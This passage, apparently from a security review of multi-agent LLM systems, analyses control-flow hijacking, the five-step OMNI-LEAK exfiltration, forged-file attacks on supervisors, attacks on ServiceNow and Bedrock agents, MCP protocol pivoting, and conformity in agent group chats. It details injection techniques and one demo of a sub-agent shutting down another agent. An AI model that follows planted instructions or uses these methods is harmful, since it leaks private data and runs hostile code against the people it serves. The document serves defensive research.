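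The security company Trail of Bits later rebuilt the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework outside the original study. In its *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a supervisor has a web agent and a code agent. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page's contents lead to the code agent running the attacker's program. This demonstration shows that the weakness extends beyond the three frameworks in the original study, but Trail of Bits did not report how often the attack succeeded.

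Another of the company's demonstrations spreads the attack over two requests. The first hostile page makes the web agent save a false user preference about how to handle code it finds online, but nothing harmful happens on that visit. When the user later asks about a different page that contains code, the web agent follows the saved preference and passes the code on to be run. The hostile output oᵢ is in the first task's trace and the attacker's action is in the second's, so someone who examines only the second trace will not find where the attack began.

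### Why a fixed order did not help

An attacker can redirect a system even when no model decides which agent acts next. One of the three AutoGen methods uses a fixed rotation, while the other two let a planning supervisor or a selecting model choose the next agent. All three were vulnerable. Their averages for the web attack were 67%, 70% and 77%, so the rotation was within ten points of both alternatives.

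When agents take turns in rotation, the hostile text cannot make the code agent's turn come sooner. But by the time that turn comes, the web agent has posted its report in the transcript, where the agents that write and run code read it.

A rotation that includes the code agent gives the attacker one advantage, because every task eventually reaches that agent. A supervisor can leave the code agent idle when a task doesn't need it, so the attacker has to get the supervisor to call it. A fixed order protects the system when no agent that acts after the one reading the injected text can do harm, as in a program that reads a page, summarises it and stops.

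In the Google version of the attack, the web agent itself handed control to the code agent, using the framework's built-in transfer function. A check that examined only the supervisor's decisions would have missed this transfer.

Attackers can also exploit a supervisor's choice of agent even when no agent can run arbitrary code. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. In one attack, injected text led the supervisor to send work that needed a compliance check to the code agent, which had no instructions about compliance. This worked in 32% of attempts. Attacks on the step where the supervisor combines results worked in 28%, and attacks meant to keep it from ending the task worked in 24%.

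Although the paper is recent, those figures belong with the older results because the system ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. The paper gives the highest rate among the three models for each attack, and the researchers reworked attack texts that failed at first. The 32% rate therefore applies to a persistent attacker targeting the most vulnerable of the three models.

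### Why one agent's refusal does not protect the system

Some agents in the 2025 experiment refused to take part or described the content as dangerous, but the system still ran the hostile code. According to Trail of Bits, one of the attack's main features is that it can succeed even when an individual agent explicitly recognises the text as unsafe.

When a single agent working for a user refuses a step, the refusal normally goes to the user and the attempt ends. In a supervisor system, the refusal goes to the supervisor instead. A refusal looks much like a failure to the supervisor, and the usual response to a failed step is to try another way. The supervisor may rephrase the request, split it into smaller steps or assign it to a different agent. The new agent then receives the request without the context that led the first one to refuse.

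An agent can also recognise that an injected instruction is dangerous and still pass it on. Suppose the database agent reports that Mark's record contains a suspicious demand to notify an outside address, and quotes the address. A careful supervisor would stop there, but one focused on opening the record could overlook the one-sentence warning and tell the messaging agent to contact that address.

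Persistence makes occasional compliance more likely. If agents refuse each attempt with probability r, independently of one another, and the supervisor makes k attempts, then at least one attempt succeeds with probability

1 − rᵏ

If agents refuse 90% of the time and a supervisor tries five times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 41%, assuming refusals are independent. In practice, copies of one model tend to refuse the same things, which lowers the chance, while a supervisor that rewords its request after every refusal raises it. Developers usually limit rounds and restarts to control cost, but the limit also caps the number of attempts.

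One of the recorded AutoGen attacks succeeded with an older injection template and no imitation error report, so the near-zero result for those templates is not exactly zero. An agent objected in that case, but the supervisor's effort to complete the task was enough to get past the objection.

An agent's refusal stops the whole system only if the program running the agents enforces it, for instance by ending the task. If the refusal enters the supervisor's context as ordinary text, the supervisor decides how to interpret it.

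### Whether this differs in kind from indirect prompt injection

The main reason to treat control-flow hijacking as a separate kind of attack is that systems that ignored older attack templates ran hostile code more than half the time when the injected text looked like an error. Triedman and colleagues also stress that the attack works even when the individual agents resist direct and indirect injection. On this view, the flaw lies in the connections between agents, so testing each agent alone would not reveal it.

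Standard definitions of indirect prompt injection still cover the attack. Under the definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker's instructions only need to be in outside content that an agent retrieves during a task. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar test for what it calls agent hijacking. It gives an agent a legitimate task that exposes it to hostile data, and counts a hijack if the agent completes the attacker's task instead. Neither definition depends on how many agents the text passes through first. Trail of Bits likewise calls the attack a variant of prompt injection that targets control flow.

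The comparison with older templates is also weaker than it looks, because it changed the wording of the attack and kept the system the same, and wording alone can make a large difference. *IterInject* (2026) tested injections on four current models, each working as a single agent. The benchmark's own attack prompts had almost no effect. When a program repeatedly rewrote the prompts based on each failure, total success rose to between 33% and 90%. With Qwen3.5-27B, the share of tests that ended in direct harm rose from 0% to 67%.

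None of those tests involved a second agent, so the contrast between almost none and more than half does not by itself show that connections between agents caused the damage. The old templates may have been out of date. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test the same hostile text and the same model on one agent with all the tools and on a team that divides them.

The refusal cases are better evidence that multi-agent systems differ from single agents. In those cases, one agent had already refused, and the attack succeeded because another could act in its place. A single-agent system has no other agent to do this, although it can still reverse its own refusal at a later step. It seems fair to class control-flow hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection that exploits a weakness single agents don't have. A good score on single-agent tests therefore doesn't show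 that a multi-agent system is secure.

### What tests on newer models have found

In July 2025 Trail of Bits warned that more capable models showed higher attack rates. Results from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. On MultiAgentDojo, a set of injection tests for multi-agent systems, attacks on undefended systems succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, but never on those using GPT-5.5. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) cautions that attackers who adapt to their target might still succeed.

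*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that the 2025 study lacked. Wang and Mannby tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and varied whether the supervisor read some files itself or sent a sub-agent to read them. In Claude Code, the supervisor ran on Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent on Haiku 4.5. The Codex tests used GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra.

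The systems had to answer 180 questions about invented people and events, such as who designed a treaty. For each question, one genuine file contained the answer, and the researchers added forged files that supported a wrong one. Each forgery had two visible flaws. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line found in every genuine record. The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement answered with the wrong answer that the forgeries supported.

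| Product and type of forgery | Supervisor reads the files | Weaker model reads alone | Supervisor uses weaker sub-agent | Supervisor uses equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, notice of correction | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
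| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
| Codex, notice of correction | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |

A supervisor was almost never fooled by the expert's note when it read the files itself, but it was fooled in 20 or 44 cases when a weaker model read them for it. Delegating to an equally strong sub-agent did not cause this harm, nor did delegating when the files contained no forgeries. The harm therefore came from having a less careful model read the files, which developers often do to save money.

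The title overstates the result in one respect, because the system did considerably better than its weakest part. Against the combined forgeries, Haiku 4.5 working alone gave the forger's answer to 136 questions, while the system containing it did so for 75. The abstract's claim that strong supervisors almost never err also omits the forgeries that fooled them without help, such as the correction notice that misled Codex on 172 questions. When the researchers removed the two flaws from that notice, the Claude Code supervisor accepted it 175 times and the Codex supervisor accepted it every time, which is unsurprising because nothing visible then marked it as false.

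The study also measured how much a sub-agent's warning helps the supervisor. In the combined test, Opus 5 noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it opened the forged file, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. The supervisor still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%), compared with 54 of the 84 runs (64%) in which the report left out the warning. The warnings probably helped, but the supervisor still made more errors than the single one it made when it saw the evidence. With the expert's note, the difference between reports with and without a warning was small enough to be chance.

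Wang and Mannby suspect that a supervisor has no occasion to check when it delegates. In the combined test, the Claude Code supervisor averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, because delegation also changes what the supervisor sees. The attack failed in a code repository, where a quick search would settle the question.

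In simulations, the receiving model accepted a false report in 85% of runs when it came as a sub-agent's tool result and in 46% when the same words came as a message from a peer. This fits the explanation that control-flow hijacking works because a supervisor trusts hostile text the way it trusts its own sub-agents.

However, the forged records contained no orders and the systems only had to answer questions, so the test measured whether they believed false information, not whether their sequence of calls changed. When the researchers planted an explicit instruction to automated readers, the systems resisted it in every test. The researchers also made the supervisors delegate, by removing their file tools in Claude Code and by telling them to delegate in Codex. The results do not show how often a current supervisor would run hostile code after reading a fake error report.

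*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case involving hostile code but gives no rate. A user asked for more free disk space, and the supervisor, running on the model Minimax-M3, had access to a cleaning script with hidden destructive commands. It listed the script's folder but did not open the script. It then gave the whole job to a sub-agent that the researchers had labelled as a leading model but that actually ran on the weaker Minimax-M2.5. The sub-agent read the script, ran it in its supposedly safe mode and reported 476 MB recovered. The supervisor accepted the report without asking another agent to verify it.

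## How a compromised sub-agent uses the permissions of others

Control-flow hijacking can also give attackers data they are not authorized to read. If an attacker plants a record where a privileged user's agents will read it, the record can lead one agent to fetch the data and another to send it outside the company.

### From a planted record to a stolen list

Naik and colleagues call this attack OMNI-LEAK and demonstrated it in the example system, where the target is the private table of social security numbers. The attack has five steps:

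1. The attacker writes instructions into the department field of one public record.
2. A user with the right to see private data asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in, and the supervisor passes it to the database agent.
3. While looking up the answer, the database agent reads the planted record, follows its instructions and fetches the social security numbers. The database allows this because the agent is working for a privileged user.
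4. The database agent returns the numbers to the supervisor with a request to email them to the attacker's address.
5. The supervisor tells the messaging agent to send the email, and the messaging agent sends it.

The database agent and the messaging agent are both confused deputies. The attacker uses the database agent's permission to read the private table and the messaging agent's permission to send email. No part of the system checks whether the user wanted these numbers sent to this address.

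Sub-agents in this design have no information about each other, but this gives little protection in OMNI-LEAK, although Naik and colleagues note that it should limit the harm a compromised sub-agent can do. The database agent only has to pass on a request, because the supervisor can identify the messaging agent as the one able to carry it out.

The paper's formal appendix describes a slightly different route, in which the planted text reaches the supervisor and the supervisor then orders the database agent to fetch the private data. Here the database agent is obeying its supervisor, so training it to ignore orders in database records would not stop the theft.

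### How often the theft succeeded

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, using the same model for every agent in the system. They wrote ten attack texts, each in two versions. In the explicit version, the attacker knows the name of the private table and includes the exact query that reads it. In the implicit version, the attacker doesn't know how the database is organised. They ran each version with five harmless questions and three databases, which had 5, 20 or 100 rows per table, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as a success only if the expected numbers arrived at the attacker's address.

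The paper reports the expected number of queries for a successful attack:

E = total runs ÷ successful runs, rounded up

Each combination of model, version and database had 500 runs, so a value of 500 means that the attack worked once.

| Model | Queries per theft, explicit version | Queries per theft, implicit version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
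| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | no thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no thefts | no thefts |

The ranges cover the three databases. A few values differ between the paper's tables (GPT-4.1 mini's is 9 in one and 13 in another), but the overall pattern is the same. Hiding the database's structure slowed the attacker but did not stop the attack, and the database's size made no consistent difference. All five models are now more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

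For the three models that leaked regularly, the averages probably understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the most effective text. Some of the ten texts included a claim that the request was blocked until the agent took an extra step, some an appeal to an audit policy, and some a demand for a fixed output format. One combined all three. The fixed format almost never worked on GPT-4.1, but the combined text worked about once in 10 to 17 queries in the implicit version, compared with once in 34 to 56 for all ten texts together. An attacker could find this out by trying the texts on the same model beforehand.

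However, failed attempts often left traces. With GPT-4.1 and the medium database, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 98% to 63% when an explicit attack was present. At one theft per 17 queries, users would have received about six wrong answers for each theft. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the choice of questions, since one asks for the longest department name and the planted text is in that field. Still, a company that investigates strange answers has some chance of finding the planted record before the attack succeeds.

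### What a 1-in-500 rate means for a company of 100

Naik and colleagues warn that attacks with low success rates can still be dangerous. They calculate that in a company of 100 people, an attack that works once in 500 queries could leak sensitive data within five days, assuming each employee makes one query a day.

The five-day wait is an average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 18% after the first day (1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰) and 63% after the fifth. The attack can still succeed after a failed attempt, because the planted record stays in the table until someone removes it. GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once in seven queries even when the attacker knew nothing about the database. At that rate, the average wait would be about half an hour if the day's queries were spread over eight working hours.

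The calculation also assumes that all 100 employees have access to the private table and that every query reads the planted record. All five test questions were about departments, so the agent had good reason to read that field each time. If only ten employees had access, and one in ten of their queries read the record, the company would make one relevant query a day. The average wait would then be 500 working days, or about two years.

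The rate of 1 in 500 is uncertain. It matches o4-mini's only success, which came in a set of 500 runs, and the true rate behind that result could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The attack never worked in o4-mini's other 2,500 runs. The example is most useful as a reminder to multiply a success rate by the number of queries, using figures for the company in question.

### A strong supervisor over weak sub-agents

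In a smaller test, Naik and colleagues used the most resistant model they had tested, Claude Sonnet 4, to supervise sub-agents running on the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. The attacker needed 6 to 16 queries per theft, depending on the database and the version of the attack. The stronger supervisor helped only a little, since the attacker needed 4 to 9 queries when the whole system ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

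With the roles reversed, GPT-4.1 mini supervised sub-agents running on Sonnet 4. The attack never worked in four of the six settings and needed 84 and 250 queries in the other two.

Naik and colleagues attribute the difference to what the supervisor reads. Sonnet 4 often recognised the planted text as suspicious when it read the text directly, but as supervisor it received only a paraphrase from the database agent, GPT-4.1 mini. The paraphrase obscured the purpose of the attacker's instruction and contained nothing that pointed to malicious content.

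This agrees with Wang and Mannby's finding that weaker sub-agents often left the signs of a forgery out of their reports. But the mixed-model test doesn't isolate the effect of the paraphrase. The database agent is the first to read the planted text and the only one that can read the private table, so its refusal would end the attack whatever the supervisor saw. The test changed the messaging agent's model at the same time. A cleaner test would keep the models fixed and vary whether the supervisor receives the original record or the paraphrase.

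Under either explanation, this evidence suggests that a developer who can afford only one strong model should use it for the agent that reads text written by strangers, even though the supervisor's role seems more important.

### Copying the data to a public table

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record applies only to theft by email. Naik and colleagues also tested systems with no messaging agent. In these, the planted text instructed the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them with his ordinary rights.

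When the attack text contained the exact query, Sonnet 4 copied the numbers about once in 9 to 15 queries. It had never emailed them in 3,000 runs, despite nearly identical persuasion and wording. In the logs of the email version, the database agent called the record a malicious injection and ignored it. In the copying version, it treated similar text as a message about a blocked request and tried to work around the block. Naik and colleagues hypothesise that Anthropic may have trained the model to recognise phishing, of which an unfamiliar email address is a typical sign.

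The researchers ran the copying attack both on a database agent working alone and on the same agent under a supervisor, a comparison missing from the 2025 study by Triedman and colleagues. The table gives the expected number of queries per successful attack for the implicit version on the small, medium and large databases.

| Model | Database agent alone | Database agent under a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
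| GPT-4.1 mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 |
| o4-mini | 250, 250, never | 225, 500, 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never, never, never | 78, 450, 500 |

With GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded about 8 times in 1,500 runs on the single agent and about 31 times under a supervisor, a difference too large to attribute to chance. GPT-4.1 mini also became more vulnerable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less vulnerable. Most of the values for o4-mini and Sonnet 4 are based on one or two successes.

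Adding a supervisor can make the same model more vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but it doesn't always. Naik and colleagues conclude only that safety in a single-agent test does not predict safety in a multi-agent system, and vice versa. The increase may be partly because they instructed the supervisor to follow up when a sub-agent's answer was unclear. Each follow-up sends the database agent back to the planted record, which gives the attack another chance to work.

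### Requests from other agents

A supervisor that acts on its database agent's report is trusting another agent, and models may trust agents more than they trust people. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) reports that *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci and colleagues, 2025) found 100% compliance with malicious requests from peer agents, even in models that resisted the identical request as a direct injection.

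If that holds generally, testing a model with hostile user messages is a poor guide to how it will behave inside a team. But Cai and colleagues mention the result in a single sentence, without listing the models or giving the number of trials, and later evidence is more mixed. In Wang and Mannby's simulations, the receiving model believed a peer's false report much less often than a sub-agent's. Their test measured belief in a false statement rather than obedience to a harmful request, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that trust depends on the sender's apparent role as well as on whether the sender is an agent.

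A hostile agent can also try more than once. Unlike a planted record, which the attacker writes in advance, it can hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. Unit 42 describes an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a rogue agent builds trust over several exchanges before exploiting it. The researchers found no flaw in the protocol connecting the agents and point instead to the common practice of designing agents to trust their collaborators by default.

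### What a new sub-agent inherits

In the example system, a developer decides in advance what each agent can do. Some newer frameworks let an agent create sub-agents while it works, and each sub-agent needs a source of context and permissions. Cai and colleagues examined this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and compared it with two others, Hermes and Agent Zero.

An OpenClaw sub-agent normally receives far more information and access than its task needs. It gets the parent's instruction files and chat history, and it can fall back on the parent's login credentials. It can also use every tool except those that manage sessions, so it can run commands on the computer, change files and browse the web. By contrast, LangChain's default gives a sub-agent only its own instructions and one query.

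Write m(a) for everything in the memory of parent a, and m(b) for the memory of a sub-agent b that it creates. If the framework copies everything, then at the moment of creation

m(b) = m(a)

Any instruction planted in m(a) is therefore also in m(b), and it passes to every sub-agent that b creates. One injection into the main agent can be enough to reach all its descendants. Cai and colleagues limit this conclusion to sub-agents that have a continuing conversation. A sub-agent created for a single task inherits the injection only if the parent includes that part of its context in the sub-agent's instructions.

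To show that a sub-agent inherits the main agent's instructions, researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and gave the sub-agent no instructions about the file. The sub-agent still read out the file when a message to it contained the word. The test shows that instructions carry over, but it doesn't measure how often a model would obey a harmful instruction, because this one was harmless.

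Two other demonstrations concern permissions. In one, a sub-agent ran a hostile program disguised as an audio file and set it to start whenever the user logged in, and the framework did not intervene. The researchers had switched on command-line access and gave the sub-agent its orders directly, so the test shows what an already compromised sub-agent can do. In the other, a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin followed an instruction in a message to shut down a second sub-agent that was tracking the price, although neither was in charge of the other. This would be more dangerous if the second sub-agent were a safety monitor.

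Cai and colleagues also argue that removing planted text from the parent agent doesn't help sub-agents that already exist, because each keeps its own copy. This follows from the way OpenClaw copies memory, but their experiment tested a different problem, in which a sub-agent changed a shared file after the main agent had checked that it was safe. The main agent's approval was then out of date. Any two programs that share a file can run into this problem.

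The demonstrations also worked with five models from other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the framework. They give no success rates. Hermes and Agent Zero were harder to exploit because their sub-agents start from a short description of their role, and Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. But neither framework strictly limits a sub-agent to the tools its role requires. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the added safety to missing features, so it could disappear as the developers add them.

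### ServiceNow: agents that recruit each other

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in commercial products. Now Assist adds AI agents to ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. The security company AppOmni showed how a user who could only create tickets could read a ticket that the system would not let them open.

The attack relied on a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that cannot finish a job find another that can. This was possible because, by default, the available language models supported discovery, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place into one team, and each published agent was visible to the rest of its team. According to AppOmni, most administrators don't know that the components behind the feature exist.

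An AppOmni researcher created a ticket as a low-privileged user and put instructions in its description. An administrator then asked a Now Assist agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, but the instructions led it to recruit a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the researcher's ticket, which he could read. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights because, by default, Now Assist agents use the permissions of whoever starts the interaction.

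This is the copying attack from OMNI-LEAK in a real product, and again the attacker needed no outgoing email. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to email data out and to give the attacker's account administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. AppOmni gives no severity rating. Its researcher Aaron Costello largely agreed with ServiceNow, telling The Hacker News (2025) that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", but he thought that made the discovery more alarming. Customers can prevent the attack by changing the settings, but they first need to know that the settings matter.

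AppOmni recommends that tools which edit records or send email wait for a person's approval, and says the attacks work only when tools run without supervision. It also recommends small teams of agents, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot recruit one with greater powers. Finally, it recommends continuous monitoring, in which it has a commercial interest. AppOmni (2025) announced a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents in the same month that the press reported the finding. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but AppOmni doesn't report how often it failed.

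### Amazon Bedrock: an attacker who is the user

Unit 42, acting as an ordinary chatbot user, reached other agents' tools in Amazon's Bedrock service without planting a record or waiting for a privileged user. It attacked Amazon's teaching example, in which a supervisor directs three agents that advise on energy use.

The researchers first worked out whether requests went through the supervisor or a router. Next they got the supervisor to describe the other agents in general terms, despite instructions not to reveal them. They then used the supervisor's messaging function to send text unchanged to an agent of their choice. Finally, the solar-panel agent opened a support ticket asking for a refund and free credits for the attacker. That agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar-panel problems it could not solve.

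The same approach would fail against the private table in the example system because the database agent there has only the current user's rights. In the Bedrock example, the ticket tool acted for any user who could get the agent to call it. A developer therefore needs to know whose permissions each agent uses. When an agent uses the current user's permissions, the main danger is that a privileged user's agent will read hostile text. Anyone who can reach an agent through the supervisor may be able to use any permissions the agent has of its own.

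Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself and gives no severity rating. It first ran its attacks with Amazon's protections off. When it followed Amazon's advice and turned on the built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, the guardrail stopped all the attacks it had demonstrated. That result covers only one small application and one model (Amazon's Nova Premier), and the researchers had not designed the attacks to get past the guardrail.

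### Protocol pivoting: instructions that cross between systems

Agents from different companies can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate work to each other. *Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, argues that each protocol's security model rests on the assumption that the protocol operates alone. An attacker could therefore enter through one protocol and use the trust between the two to gain powers that only the other provides.

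The preprint describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who gets in through a tool connection exploits the trust between agents to gain more privileges. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one to get access to tools. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes how an agent behaves in the other.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who proposed the idea, also wrote security advice for developers. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) is an individual draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no formal standing there.

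In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would make the same mistake if the problem was structural. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations have since fixed server-side request forgery flaws he found. In these flaws, an MCP server contacts a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it leads, so whoever steers the agent can make the server contact systems inside the company's network. The attacker uses the server's network access, much as OMNI-LEAK uses a user's right to read a table.

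The table combines the cases in Stanciuc's article with a case from the French report *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, which took place at the security company Rapid7.

| Organisation | Problem | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Database toolbox followed redirects without checking the destination | 8.0 out of 10 | Fixed, with lists of allowed and blocked addresses |
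| JPMorgan Chase | One of two document tools fetched any address it received | Medium, according to Mohiuddin | Fixed |
| Weaviate, a database company | Google module's endpoint settings were too open | Not reported | Fixed by allowing only Google addresses |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | Open-data server fetched addresses supplied to it | Not reported | Fixed |
| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | Same type of flaw | Not reported | Fixed |
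| Rapid7 | MCP-related flaw | 2.7 out of 10 | Fixed in September 2026 |
| Five US federal servers | Findings by Mohiuddin | Not reported | Still open, according to Mohiuddin |

Google's public advisory confirms the flaw in its toolbox and credits Mohiuddin, but much of the rest comes from his account. The JPMorgan case supports his argument that the mistake is easy to make. The bank adapted its tool from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's changes introduced the flaw.

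The fixes are good evidence that separate teams keep making one old mistake, but weaker evidence for protocol pivoting. According to the French report, an attacker could in every case make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. However, the repairs that Stanciuc describes in detail concern which addresses a server may contact, and an attacker can exploit that flaw with only one agent and one protocol.

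Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, regards protocol pivoting as a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. That classification is reasonable for how the attacker gets in, because the attack still depends on a model following hostile text. Mohiuddin uses a separate name because each protocol checks what enters it, but nobody monitors the handoff between protocols, where information about who authorised a request is easily lost.

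The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. No developer can yet guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, but programmers have known how to prevent request forgery for about 20 years. A server that properly checks each address before contacting it will not connect to internal systems, even if the attacker fully controls the agent.

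## How false claims and instructions spread in a shared chat

In the supervisor attacks, hostile text had to pass from a sub-agent to the supervisor and then to another sub-agent. In a group chat, the first agent only has to post the text once, because every participant reads the same transcript.

The post then stays in the transcript, and agents read it again on each later turn. If a model picks the next speaker, the post can also affect that choice. For example, a post claiming that somebody must send an email makes the model more likely to pick the messaging agent.

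### Counting the readers of one message

Suppose five agents take turns for three rounds, each turn is one call to a model, and the first speaker posts a hostile message it found on a web page. The four other agents all read it. The message is in the context on all 14 turns that follow, two of which belong to the agent that posted it. With n agents and R rounds, the number of later turns that include a message from the first turn is

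nR − 1

If a language model picks the speakers, it also reads the message before each of the 14 turns, which brings the total to 28 readings.

Suppose one of four sub-agents picks up the same message under a supervisor that forwards only what each job requires. The sub-agent reports the message, and 14 turns follow, alternating between the supervisor and a sub-agent with a clean context. The supervisor reads the message on each of its seven turns. No other agent reads it during these turns unless a job requires it. If one of the seven jobs does, one sub-agent reads the message once, for a total of eight readings by two agents.

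The supervisor is therefore about as exposed as a member of the chat. The supervisor-led design protects the specialists, which matters because they usually have the dangerous tools. In the example system, the messaging agent under a supervisor reads the hostile text only if the supervisor includes it in an order, but in a group chat it reads the text regardless of what the other agents do.

A false report doesn't necessarily do more harm because more agents read it. In Wang and Mannby's simulations, models believed a false report less often when it came from a peer than when a sub-agent returned it as a result, so each agent that reads it in a chat may be less likely to believe it. More agents can also object where everyone can see.

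### Who wrote the message

A reader who knew that a sentence came from a web page could treat it with suspicion. But in a transcript, the author's name is usually just more text, and models don't identify authors reliably even when the program marks each message properly. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested this directly by choosing a short snippet that appeared only once in a conversation, asking the model whether the message containing it was a tool result, and checking the answer.

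The models relied partly on content and partly on formatting to tell messages apart, and an attacker can fake both. In one condition, the researchers put the contents of several consecutive messages into a single message, so that parts of it read as if someone else had written them. In another, they imitated the structure that separates messages. Fake versions of the special markers that models use to separate messages were particularly effective. The researchers attribute this to the markers misleading the model about content and structure at once.

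In a group chat, a web agent that posts a page in full may appear to be posting messages from several colleagues. A supervisor can misread its sub-agents' reports in the same way, but the confusion then affects only the supervisor.

### Conformity

Objections help only if the agents that raise them don't back down. One reason they might back down is conformity, which here means moving towards an answer because the majority holds it.

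In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven companies to judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The models first voted alone, then voted again in three more rounds, each time after seeing the other six verdicts and an excerpt of the reasoning behind each. After the first of these rounds, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the changes in verdict, 96.3% were towards the majority the model had just seen.

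The unanimity and accuracy figures cover the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. The 96.3% figure comes from a larger set of 323 programs with readable verdicts in the first two votes. The excluded programs were harder, and the judges had disagreed more about them, so the figures describe the easier cases.

The panel's mistakes became harder to spot. At first the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds the majority was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. One judge had correctly found a bug but withdrew its objection, saying that most reviewers had judged the program correct.

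To find the cause, Shu repeated the second vote under several conditions, using 280 programs.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Nothing, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% |

Most of the new agreement appeared when the judges reconsidered with no information about each other. Seeing other verdicts mainly affected the direction in which judges changed their own. When the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of changes still went towards the majority the judge saw, which suggests that an attacker who could fake several votes would not need good arguments. An attacker who controls only one of seven judges has a harder job, because one vote rarely changes which side appears to have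 the majority.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated conformity from changes an agent makes on its own, using five copies of GPT-4o and multiple-choice questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, an agent changed its answer 37% of the time. Of the answers that agents kept, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer once the agent could see what the others had chosen. Counting every change as conformity would therefore greatly overstate it.

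These switches helped slightly more often than they hurt. Of the 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers also controlled the answers of an agent's four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when all four peers were wrong, and 14.0% of the time when only one of them was right. A second correct peer lifted its accuracy to 61.2%, and a third lifted it to 89.2%. So when three peers repeat a falsehood, a single honest peer does little to help the agent answer correctly.

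GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models vary a lot in how often they change their answers. On the same kind of question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. In Shu's panel, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing the other verdicts, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%.

An agent that gives in may not have changed its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models and found that agents which yielded to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. But the group chat contains only what the agents write, so other agents and any human reading it see agreement.

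### Repetition

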